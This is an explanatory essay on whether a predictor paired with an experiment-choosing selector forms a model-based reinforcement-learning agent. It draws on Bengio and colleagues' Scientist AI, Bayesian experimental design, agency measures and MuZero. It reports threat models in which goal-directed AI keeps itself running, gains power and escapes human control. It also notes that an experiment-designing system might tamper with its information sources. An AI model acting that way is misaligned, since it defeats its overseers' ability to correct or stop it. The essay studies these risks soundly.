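# Is a predictor that chooses experiments a model-based agent?

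## What it means for a predictor to choose experiments

Some researchers who worry about the dangers of powerful artificial intelligence propose building systems that only predict. A predictor outputs probabilities for statements or outcomes, such as that a compound binds to a protein or that a bridge holds under a given load. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such system, the Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want a system without goals because they think almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and to gain power, and people might then be unable to stop it.

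Prediction alone is of limited use to science once the existing data leave a question open, because somebody has to decide which measurement to make next. A fairly short program, called a selector, can make that decision by querying the predictor about each candidate experiment, scoring the answers and picking one. Critics say that a predictor and a selector together make up a model-based reinforcement-learning agent, and that the combination therefore has the risks of agents again.

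### The research cycle

Suppose a laboratory's cell cultures keep dying. Bacteria may have contaminated them, or the growth medium may be too acidic, and both hypotheses fit the evidence so far. The staff choose a test, run it, use the result to revise their opinion of the two hypotheses, and choose the next test. Bengio and colleagues describe scientific discovery as this cycle of data, competing theories, an experiment that could tell the theories apart, and new data.

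Statisticians have a formal version of this, called Bayesian experimental design, in which the opinions are probabilities and a formula ranks the tests. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes its step-by-step form as a loop: choose the design expected to give the most information, run the experiment, update the probabilities, and repeat.

The predictor supplies the loop with the current probability of each hypothesis and the probability of each possible test result if a given hypothesis were true. The probabilities of the hypotheses together form the system's belief state. The world model is the learned part that gives the likely results of an experiment nobody has run yet. The rest of the loop is the selector, which consists of the list of candidate experiments, the score, and the search for the highest-scoring one.

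*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes the same distinction. It calls a world model "descriptive" because the model approximates what follows from an action, and a planner "normative" because the planner uses those predictions to choose actions that optimise some objective. Keeping the two separate helps engineers tell whether a failure came from the model's predictions, the objective or the search. It also lets one model serve many planners. If engineers replace a score that counts information with one that counts the money a result would bring in, the planner will choose different experiments, even though the predictor's parameters are unchanged.

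Technicians or laboratory robots run the chosen test. Ordinary program code around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, sends them the choice and returns the result to the model.

### Entropy and expected information gain

Bayes' rule governs the update. If experiment e gives result y, the new probability of hypothesis h is

p(h | y, e) = p(h) × p(y | h, e) / p(y | e)

Here p(h) is the prior, the probability before the experiment, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the probability after it. A hypothesis gains probability when the observed result was more likely under it than on average across all the hypotheses.

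To rank experiments one also needs a number for how uncertain a belief state is. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in his theory of communication, does that job:

H = −Σ p(h) × log₂ p(h)

The unit is the bit. Two equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, a split of 90 to 10 has 0.47 bits, and certainty has none. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Shannon's work to measure how much an experiment teaches. The information gain is the entropy before the experiment minus the entropy after it. Since nobody knows the result in advance, the selector takes an average over the possible results, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and this average is the expected information gain:

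EIG(e) = H[p(h)] − Σ p(y | e) × H[p(h | y, e)]

with the sum running over the results y. Lindley applied the measure to problems where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", a distinction on which much of the later dispute turns.

The expected information gain has a second form that is easier to compute from a predictor. A program draws a hypothesis at random from the belief state and simulates a result under it. It then takes the logarithm of that result's probability under the hypothesis and subtracts the logarithm of the result's probability averaged over all the hypotheses. The mean of this difference approaches the expected information gain as the number of draws grows. As Rainforth and colleagues point out, the definition requires only a way to simulate the unknown quantity and the result together. So a predictor that can simulate experiments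 already contains what an information-seeking selector requires, and the selector itself can be a small piece of code. It may be slow, however, because outside special cases the averaged probability has no exact solution and must be estimated again for every simulated result.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains the formula in terms of everyday forecasting. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to the hypotheses, can revise them after seeing the result, and is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true hypothesis. The expected information gain is exactly how much she can expect the revision to improve her score.

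### A worked example

If the two explanations for the dead cultures each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. The laboratory can run only one of two tests.

In the first experiment, a technician smears some of the culture on a plate and waits for colonies. Colonies appear with probability 0.9 if bacteria are the cause and 0.1 if the acid is. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, so the overall probability of colonies is 0.5. If colonies appear, the probability of the bacterial hypothesis rises to 90%; if they don't, it falls to 10%. Either result leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

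In the second test, the technician holds the flask to the light and judges whether it looks cloudy. The probability that it does is 0.6 under the bacterial hypothesis and 0.4 under the acid one. Either result moves the belief state only to a 60/40 split, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The gain is only 0.03 bits, so the selector picks the plate.

An experiment gets a high score when the hypotheses assign different probabilities to its possible results. Tossing a fair coin would score zero. Its result is as unpredictable as a two-way result can be, but both hypotheses assign heads the same probability, so the toss cannot help to distinguish them.

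If colonies appear, the belief state becomes 90 to 10 and the cycle begins again. A second plate of the same kind would yield only 0.21 bits of information on average, because there is less left to learn. A negative result would leave the staff less sure than before, returning the two hypotheses to 50% each and raising the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1. The average information gain over possible results, however, is never negative.

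All these figures come from the predictor. If colonies actually grow half the time whatever the cause, the selector will still order the plate, and the belief state will shift in response to noise. Rainforth and colleagues warn that Bayesian design, especially its step-by-step form, can go badly wrong when no setting of the model matches the real process.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

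Bengio and colleagues use "agent" to mean a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. A standard way to make an agent is reinforcement learning, in which developers train the system with numerical rewards instead of showing it correct answers.

In chess, for example, the state is the position on the board, and an action is a move. The reward is a number that the programmers assign to what happens, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The policy is the rule for choosing a move in a given position. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over the rest of the game, usually with later rewards counting for less. The horizon is the number of future steps included in that total.

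Planning means comparing courses of action by their predicted results before taking one. Some chess networks propose a move without searching, so any foresight they have comes from training. Other programs search through a tree of moves and replies, which requires a model that gives the position after each move. In chess, the rules provide this model, but a kitchen robot has to learn from experience what happens when it pulls on a drawer. A system that learns how its actions change the world, and then uses what it has learned to choose actions by their predicted reward, is doing model-based reinforcement learning.

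### The agent objection

The objection is that a predictor plus a selector has the structure of a model-based agent, and so has its risks. A chess program predicts where each move leads, scores the predictions and plays the best move. A laboratory's program likewise predicts what each test would show, scores the predictions and orders the best test. The two programs do the same thing if we treat the belief state as the state, the experiment as the action and the information gain as the reward. The field itself describes such systems in similar terms. *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research* (2026) describes a world model that evaluates candidate experiments and a "planner agent" that ranks them, using a score that combines expected information gain with predicted utility, feasibility, cost and safety risk.

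In an online comment on the Scientist AI paper, Raymond D used a chess example to challenge the distinction between predicting and acting. The paper counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but says that an ordinary classifier, trained to assign accurate probabilities to categories, has no goal. Raymond D argued that one could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality, and it would become a player once somebody treated its outputs as moves. The example shows that outputting only probabilities offers no protection once a rule turns the outputs into actions. It shows less about experiments, because the quality of a chess move already means its contribution to winning. Whether information gain resembles winning in the relevant way is a separate question.

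Proponents differ on what role the predictor should have in experiments. Bengio's earlier blog post, *AI Scientists*, took as its model a theorist who never does experiments, and listed "experimentalists" among the autonomous systems to ban unless proven safe. The 2025 paper partly departs from this by proposing a generator that samples experiments for humans to run or simulate, choosing more informative ones more often. It argues that this makes reinforcement-learning agents unnecessary for scientific discovery. It also concedes that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and that designers must guard against this.

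In *The Scientist AI*, a later overview from LawZero, which is building the system, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues return to something like the theorist. Their system runs no experiments and has no drive to settle open questions. When two theories fit the past data equally well, it averages over both. In the laboratory example above, it would leave bacteria and acid at 50% each, whereas a selector would request a plate.

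Anyone who wants the plate needs a reason to think the pair differs from an agent in ways that matter. Defenders can point to four differences.

One difference is how developers train the model. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from the results of its actions, so training strengthens whatever leads to reward. Bengio and colleagues would train their system on a static dataset, with an objective that does not depend on the system's effects on the world. LawZero calls the requirement consequence invariance: no training signal may carry information about the downstream effects of the predictor's outputs. A defender can then grant that the pair looks like an agent while it runs but deny that training shaped the predictor to steer events.

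The selector's objective may also differ. Winning at chess is a pragmatic objective, defined by which outcomes occur in the world, while expected information gain is an epistemic objective, defined by what the system will come to know. The plate scores 0.53 bits whether the cause turns out to be bacteria or acid, so the score favours neither answer. This matters because Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as a preference for one environmental outcome over another, all else being equal.

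The standard selector scores only the next experiment, so it gives no weight to what a better microscope ordered today could reveal next month. Rainforth and colleagues criticize such choices as greedy and myopic, since an early experiment affects how much the later ones can reveal. Fornasiere and colleagues instead use "myopic" to describe the training signal, which in their design concerns only the accuracy of the answer to the current query. A predictor trained that way could still supply predictions to a selector that plans twenty experiments ahead.

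The last difference is that people set the question. The formula for expected information gain doesn't specify which quantity the information is about. Rainforth and colleagues note that it can be almost any quantity, such as the parameters of a model, the optimum of a function or the accuracy of future predictions. The laboratory staff asked what was killing their cultures. If they had asked which medium gives the highest yield, the same predictor and formula could have ranked the tests quite differently.

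## How the loop maps onto model-based reinforcement learning

The agent objection rests on mapping the parts of the research loop onto those of a reinforcement-learning agent. The mapping is exact, and researchers worked it out years before anyone proposed the Scientist AI, mainly because it let them borrow planning algorithms. But it proves less about risk than one might expect, because many harmless systems fit the same form.

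### The belief state as a state

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Chess players can see the state, but the laboratory staff cannot see whether bacteria or acid is killing their cultures, so their problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. A POMDP also includes a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each hidden state.

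Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, set out the standard way to plan without seeing the state. The planner keeps a probability distribution b over the hidden states. After action a and observation o, it computes a new distribution:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

T is the probability that the action moves the hidden state from s to s′, O is the probability of seeing o in the new state, and the sum runs over the old states s. Since b′ depends only on b, a and o, the planner can treat the distribution as the state of a new, fully observable decision process called the belief MDP.

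An experiment that only measures doesn't change the hidden state. For example, smearing a sample on a plate doesn't change what is killing the culture left in the flask. T is then 1 when s′ equals s and 0 otherwise, so the sum reduces to b(s) and the formula becomes Bayes' rule as the research cycle uses it. The loop of predictor and selector is therefore a belief MDP whose actions don't change the hidden state.

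The predictor supplies the transition function. Bayes' rule determines the next belief state after each result, and the predictor gives the probability of each result. From 50/50, a plate leads to 90/10 or to 10/90, each with probability 0.5. From 90/10, a second plate leads to 98.8/1.2 with probability 0.82 and back to 50/50 with probability 0.18.

The average of the possible next beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, always equals the current belief (0.82 × 98.8% + 0.18 × 50% ≈ 90%). A selector that can only measure therefore has no experiment that it predicts will, on average, make the bacterial hypothesis more probable. Most decision processes don't follow this rule. In chess, for example, some moves raise the chance of winning and others lower it.

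With the drop in entropy as the reward, the value of having n experiments left is

V_n(b) = max over e of Σ p(y | e, b) × [H(b) − H(b_y) + V_{n−1}(b_y)]

where b_y is the belief after result y and V_0 is zero. This is a Bellman equation, the equation at the centre of reinforcement learning, in which the value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and the value of what comes next. For n = 1 the last term vanishes and the equation reduces to picking the experiment with the highest expected information gain. The standard selector is the shortest case of a general planning problem.

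Researchers in experimental design arrived at the same structure. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, treat a campaign of N experiments as a chain of decisions in which each one affects the next. The state combines the belief state with a physical state, which could include the number of plates left. The action is the design of the next experiment. Each stage can carry a reward or a cost, typically money or time, and a terminal reward measures how much the experimenters learned from the whole campaign. Two familiar methods are special cases. A policy that ignores the state, and so fixes later experiments without using earlier results, is a batch design. Dropping every term after the next experiment from the objective gives the greedy selector.

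The number of possible campaigns grows exponentially with N, so Huan and Marzouk approximate the best policy. They simulate campaigns, some with random designs and some with the best policy found so far. They use these simulations to fit a formula that estimates future reward from each state, derive a better policy from the formula, and simulate again. They note that Q-learning, a well-known reinforcement-learning method, is similar.

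### Why only the first and last beliefs count

If one adds up the entropy rewards over N experiments, each intermediate entropy appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign:

[H(b₀) − H(b₁)] + [H(b₁) − H(b₂)] + … + [H(b_{N−1}) − H(b_N)] = H(b₀) − H(b_N)

Such a sum telescopes. Suppose two plates in a row grow colonies. The first moves the belief from 50/50 to 90/10 and gives a reward of 0.531 bits, and the second moves it to 98.8/1.2 and gives 0.374. The total, 0.905 bits, is the starting entropy of 1 bit minus the final 0.095. If the second plate stays clear instead, the belief returns to 50/50, the second reward is −0.531, and the total is zero.

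Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues deliberately design their rewards this way in *Active Learning of MDP Models*. Their program explores a small environment, such as a chain of five states, to learn how its actions work there. After each step, it receives a reward for the change in how much it has learned. A single reward at the end for everything learned would give the same best policy, but a planner would have to work through the entire tree of possible futures before reaching any reward. The researchers describe their method as model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning.

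Because of this cancellation, a selector with a finite list of hypotheses can never collect more than the entropy it started with, which is 1 bit in the laboratory, and it gains nothing overall by losing information and regaining it. A program that scores a point for every colony it grows could always score more with another flask. The limit doesn't make the selector stop, however. At 98.8% there are still 0.095 bits to gain, and one more plate always has a positive expected score unless somebody adds a penalty or a stopping rule.

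The intermediate entropies no longer cancel if later rewards count for less, as they often do in reinforcement learning, so the selector does better by learning early. The cancellation also depends on how information is measured. Huan and Marzouk's terminal reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the final belief from the first one, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Before an experiment, its expected value equals the expected drop in entropy, so both measures rank the candidates alike. But the totals can differ when the system is rewarded after each step. When the belief goes from 50/50 to 90/10 and back, the entropy rewards sum to zero, but the divergences between successive beliefs add up to 0.53 + 0.74 = 1.27 bits. A system trained on those divergences would be rewarded for a misleading result followed by its correction.

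### The two systems side by side

| Part | Predictor plus selector | Generic planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The belief state, plus facts about equipment and supplies that affect later tests | The agent's situation, or its beliefs about that situation |
| Action | An experiment from a list of candidates | Anything the agent can do, such as a chess move or a motor command |
| Transition model | The predicted probability of each result, followed by Bayes' rule | A model of how each action changes the environment |
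| Reward | The drop in entropy about one question | Any number the designers attach to events |
| Total reward | At most the starting entropy | Often without an upper limit |
| Horizon | One experiment in the standard selector, a whole campaign in Huan and Marzouk's version | Usually many steps |
| Search | Scoring every candidate, or searching a tree of possible campaigns | Searching a tree of possible futures, or another planning method |
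| Source of the goal | Staff name the quantity they want to know | Designers or users set the reward |
| Execution | Technicians or laboratory robots run the test | The agent's program usually sends the command itself |

Every part on the left has a counterpart on the right, and engineers can often swap one for the other. The search, for example, can carry over. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) applies Monte Carlo tree search to problems whose reward depends on the belief state. This method, familiar from Go programs, estimates the value of a move by simulating many continuations. The models are less interchangeable, since some agents, such as DeepMind's game-playing MuZero, learn a model that predicts only what they need for planning.

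The reward row contains a real mathematical difference. In an ordinary POMDP, designers attach a reward r to each hidden state and action, and the reward for a belief is the average:

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) × r(s, a)

The reward for a 50/50 belief is then the average of the rewards for being certain of bacteria and being certain of acid. Negative entropy gives 0 to both certainties but −1 to the 50/50 belief, so no rewards assigned to "bacteria" and "acid" can reproduce it. Araya-López and colleagues therefore extend the framework to rewards that can be any function of the belief, and call the result a ρPOMDP. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) notes that ordinary POMDPs are the special case in which the reward is linear in the belief, and that the wider class also covers covert control, where the designer wants an observer's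 uncertainty to grow.

A reward that is linear in the belief b can never guide a choice among pure measurements, because the average next belief, and therefore the average reward, is the same whatever the experiment. Adding one action at the end of the campaign removes this apparent divide between epistemic and pragmatic objectives. In that action, the system announces a probability q(s) for each hypothesis s and receives log q(s) for the true one. For any fixed announcement, the expected reward is Σ b(s) × log q(s), which is linear in b, as in an ordinary POMDP. The best announcement is the system's actual belief, and its expected reward is −H(b). A selector that minimises final entropy therefore chooses the same experiments as an ordinary POMDP agent rewarded in this way for its final forecast. Araya-López and colleagues mention medical diagnosis as a problem that researchers can put in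 this form, with a reward for a correct final guess.

They also address the objection that seeking information is "always a means, not an end", so a properly stated problem would reward whatever the information is for. They reply that a designer may separate looking for information from using it, as in surveillance or exploring unknown ground, where nobody can say beforehand how they will react to a discovery. The laboratory makes the same separation. Its staff want live cultures, but the selector's score counts only information about what is killing them.

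### What a shared form proves

Defenders of the predictor can grant all of this and reply that the form is too common to mean much. Any rule f that turns an input x into an output maximises the utility u(x, a) that is 1 when a = f(x) and 0 otherwise. In this sense, a vending machine and a bus timetable both maximise utility. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it may be possible to fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a purely random policy.

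That reply answers an objection based only on the fact that the selector can be written as an argmax, meaning a choice of the highest-scoring option. It is weaker against an objection based on the selector's actual code. We made up the vending machine's utility afterwards to match its behaviour, and it predicts nothing new. The selector, however, calculates a score for each experiment and compares the scores, and different scores would lead to different orders. Even so, calculating an argmax is commonplace. A spam filter calculates a probability for each of two labels and outputs the more probable one, and hardly anybody would call it an agent.

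Raymond D's chess classifier becomes a player once somebody uses its labels to choose moves. This requires a short script that connects the labels to the board by listing the legal moves, collecting their labels and playing a move labelled good.

How strongly the pair pushes towards winning depends on what the labels measure. Somebody must have derived "good" from who won, or from a strong player's judgement of who would win. If the labels had meant "popular with beginners", the same script would have produced a player who imitates beginners and often loses. A selector's label is expected information gain, so connecting the selector to a laboratory gives a system that pushes towards low entropy about the staff's question.

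Another difference between the classifier and a dedicated chess player would show only if circumstances changed. If the staff announced that from now on they would play the worst-labelled move, an honest classifier would keep its labels the same, because they describe the moves, while a player trying to win would start labelling its best moves bad. Three formal tests of agency check for roughly this kind of difference.

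### Would it choose differently if its actions had other effects?

The tests compare the selector with a fixed grid design, which takes a plate from each flask at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours whatever the earlier plates show. Both gather information, and on some flasks they would order the same lab tests.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times out of ten. If experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left. A rock that happens to block a water pipe stops the flow well, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't adapt if somebody widened the pipe. Formally, Kenton and colleagues add variables to a causal model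 to represent its mechanisms, such as how often the cheese is on the right, and check whether changing them changes the decision rule.

Suppose the laboratory switches to a new growth medium that swaps the reliability of the two tests. Colonies on the plate now barely separate the hypotheses, with probabilities of 0.6 under one and 0.4 under the other, while a cloudy flask separates them well, with 0.9 and 0.1. Once the predictor has the new figures, the plate scores 0.03 bits and the flask scores 0.53, so the selector switches to the flask and passes. The grid fails because it keeps taking plates.

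Both results depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat would not reverse itself if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with its creation process. Similarly, they find that a reinforcement-learning policy with fixed parameters generally fails the test, while the training process that produced it passes. By that reasoning, the grid passes if we include the staff who drew it up. The selector passes only if the predictor receives information about the new medium. If the predictor were trained once on old data and given no description of the new medium, the selector would not adapt its plate orders, just as the grid would not.

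Kenton and colleagues also use adaptation to tell which variables a system is trying to influence. If the two tests stay the same but colonies on a plate now bring in a large grant, a one-step selector still orders the same test, because its score has no term for the grant. It adapts to changes in how results bear on the question, but not to changes in what the results lead to. A selector that plans a long series of experiments would take more account of the grant, because the money could pay for later experiments.

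### Is a goal the shorter description?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may explain a system either by its mechanism or by beliefs and desires, whichever works better. They turn this into a calculation. An observer assigns a probability to the observed behaviour under a large mixture of "devices", which map inputs directly to outputs, and under a mixture of "agents", which pursue some goal with occasional mistakes. With equal prior odds,

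P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability that the mixture gave to what the system did.

They tested this on a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, with odds of more than 200 million to one. It classified one that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, with odds of more than 900 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because even a bad route is hard to explain without the goal. Neither the agent nor the device explanation fit random movement well, and the device explanation had a probability of 0.92.

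The fixed grid design resembles the triangle running in circles. "Take a plate every six hours" describes it completely, and adding a goal would only make the description longer. The selector's record might cover several hundred flasks with different media, prior probabilities and available tests. A table listing its choice for each combination would be very long, whereas "picks the most informative test" is short, so the selector counts as an agent by this measure.

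That result requires the observer to include information among the possible goals. Orseau and colleagues' experiments allowed four goals, one for each balloon. An observer who allowed only goals such as "grow colonies" or "save money" would find that the selector fits none of them well, and might classify it as a device. The selector's source code is also a short mechanical description of it, which computes the expected gain for each test and returns the test with the largest. If the mixture of devices contains every computer program, weighted towards the short ones, it contains this program too. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that under such a prior, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of one general interpreter to the description. A selector with simple code may then be near the boundary between agents and devices, where they put the thermostat.

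### How well does the goal predict the behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also draw on Dennett, and give a number in place of a yes or no. Someone first proposes a utility function. For every level of success that the system could reach, one then constructs the most random policy that reaches that level, so that the policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its success. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the best score that any of these policies achieves in predicting the actual choices, minus the score of uniform guessing:

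MEG = max E[log π(d)] − log(1/k)

for one decision d among k options, with the sum over decisions if there are several. In their example, a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy predicts its moves with an average log score of −0.50, blind guessing gets −0.69, and the difference is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the highest possible value for a choice between two options.

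This can be applied to a laboratory in which half the flasks contain the old medium and half the new one, with information gain as the proposed utility. The selector always chooses the better test, so its MEG is the full 0.69. The grid always chooses a plate, which is the better test for half the flasks and the worse one for the rest. No policy aimed at information gain predicts the grid's choices better than a coin toss, so the grid's MEG is zero.

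The selector's MEG is zero under some other utilities. One is the probability that the belief state assigns to bacteria after the test. Every available test leaves that probability at 50% on average, so all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the coin toss. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG is always zero for a utility that the system's decisions cannot affect. A utility that depends only on the hidden cause is an example, as long as the tests measure the cause without changing it.

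These figures depend on the mixture of media. With the old medium alone, the selector orders a plate every time, and a preference for colonies would predict that as well as a preference for information, because only plates can grow colonies. The grid would also score 0.69 towards information in that laboratory, since it would happen to make the best choice each time. The measure also ignores direction, so a selector that always ordered the least informative test would score as high as the original.

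### Where the three tests part ways

On the varied set of flasks, the selector passes all three tests with respect to information, while the grid fails all three, so the selector resembles an agent in more than notation. Bengio and colleagues use a different definition from any of these tests, requiring intelligence and the means to act on the world as well as the pursuit of goals.

The tests disagree when the same choices come from a different mechanism. Suppose the staff run the selector once for every combination of medium and belief state they expect to meet, print its choices on a card and unplug the computer. The card leads to the same experiments. Orseau and colleagues would compute the same probability as before, and MacDermott and colleagues the same MEG, because both calculations use only the choices made. Kenton and colleagues would not count the card alone as an agent, because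 it does not adapt, but they would count the card together with the process that produced it. They criticise Orseau and colleagues' approach because it can mistake accidentally perfect behaviour, such as the rock's, for agency. They add that the approach provides little evidence about a system that makes only a single two-way choice, because the description of that choice is already as short as it can be.

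The tests split differently on the chess classifier. While its labels have no effect on any game, its MEG towards winning is exactly zero. Once the script starts to play them, its MEG rises as far as the quality of the labels allows, although the classifier itself has not changed. Orseau and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without search, and find it simplest to describe that network as wanting to win. A classifier with fixed parameters fails Kenton and colleagues' test even when the script is running, because it would still recommend the old moves if somebody changed the rules of chess.

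In each test a person chooses the candidate goals or variables before calculating anything. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and in attempts to read goals from a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The laboratory example partly supports that conclusion, because the same selector scores 0.69 or zero depending on the utility one proposes. But a score is still informative if it is reported together with the proposed utility. It is more useful to describe the selector as "strongly directed at information about this question, and not at either answer to it" than as an "agent" or "non-agent". Critics and defenders could both accept that description, then argue about whether a capable system directed at information is dangerous.

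### What general agents must have learned

Another argument for the objection is that every capable agent has a world model, so a system with a very good one may seem close to being an agent. Richens and colleagues prove the premise for a broad class of agents, and their proof shows how far it supports the conclusion.

They consider an agent that receives a goal and picks actions in a finite environment that it can fully observe and whose rules don't change. A goal can be a chain of up to n subgoals, such as fetching a tool, then repairing a machine, then returning to a charger. The agent need not be perfect. Its probability of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. From the agent's choices alone, one can then work out the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

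√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has probability 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201.

The proof gives the agent a series of choices between two goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and we want to know how often the door opens. We offer the robot two goals for 100 pushes: the door opens at most r times, or more than r times. A competent robot pursues whichever is more likely, and its first action reveals its choice. As we raise r from 0 to 100, the robot at some point switches from "more than r" to "at most r". If it switches near 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. The robot's policy must encode that figure for it to choose well at every r, even if nobody designed the robot to contain a model.

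Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Their second theorem concerns myopic agents, which must reach their goals with the very next action. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is likeliest to succeed, even if it doesn't know how likely any of them is, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. For example, the one-step selector prefers the plate to a look at the flask whether the plate is right 90% or 80% of the time. Nobody could infer the figure from that choice, and a printed rule could have made the same one. The selector still has a world model, because its engineers gave it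 one. A world model in a myopic system is therefore evidence of how people built the system, but little evidence of what it pursues.

The theorems have limits that matter for laboratories, where the state is hidden. Richens and colleagues say they don't know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) studies that case. The original proof also shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not whether the agent uses it to plan.

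The converse, that a system with a good world model must be an agent, does not follow. Richens and colleagues themselves describe passive oracles as essentially world models, and as a way of avoiding agents altogether. They count Bengio and colleagues' proposal among these oracles.

Critics remain uneasy because an accurate world model contains enough information to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, with no further data from the environment. The model lacks an objective and a planning method, and a selector supplies both.

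## How the world model is trained

The goals a selector can pursue depend on what its world model predicts, which depends on how developers trained the model. Some developers train it to predict observations, regardless of how the predictions are later used. Others train it together with the agent's policy, so that it predicts rewards and little else. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor trained only for accuracy. A defender of their proposal may therefore argue that adding a selector to such a predictor does not produce a model-based agent of the usual kind.

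### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, an agent whose model learns only what is used for planning. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead with a simulator that followed the rules of the game. MuZero replaces the simulator with three functions that it learns from experience.

The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), turns past observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers. In chess, the observations are the last 100 positions. The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and an imagined move and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state, where k counts imagined moves. The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), gives each possible next move a probability p and estimates the total future reward v.

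MuZero uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts at s⁰ and moves down the tree, choosing at every node the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(Σ N(b)) / (1 + N(a))

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability f gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum runs over all moves b from that node, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried one move eight times, with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.2, and another move once, with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.5. Their scores are 0.45 and 0.69, so the search tries the second move next, although f gave it a lower probability.

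When a simulation reaches a move that the search has not tried, MuZero calls g and f once each and adds a node to the tree. It then adds the rewards along the path to the value at the end and updates the averages. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks a real move, favouring those the search tried most often.

For training, MuZero takes a position from a stored game and runs its model forward through the next five moves that it actually played. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets. The target for the reward is the reward that the game gave. The target for the value is the final result in board games, and in Atari the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows. The target for the policy is the share of simulations that the search spent on each move. The search usually improves on f's first guess, so this last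 target makes f a better guide for the next search. The loss adds up the three errors:

loss = Σ [error in reward + error in value + error in policy]

with the sum running over the imagined steps, plus a small penalty on large parameters.

This loss adjusts h, g and f together. None of its terms compares the hidden state with the real board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition from one hidden state to the next has no target of its own. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

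### Two worlds with the same value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model must get right. They start from the Bellman operator, which takes any function v that assigns a number to each state and looks one step ahead under a policy π:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)]

Here a is the action that π chooses, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. A model's version of this operator, T̃_π, uses the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, and if Π contains all policies and V contains all functions, only a perfect model does.

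A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, required only that every policy in Π have the same total value in the model as in the environment. Many imperfect models meet this requirement even when Π contains every policy, and a plan that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. One such model, of a grid world with four rooms, included many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid, but its errors cancelled out in the values.

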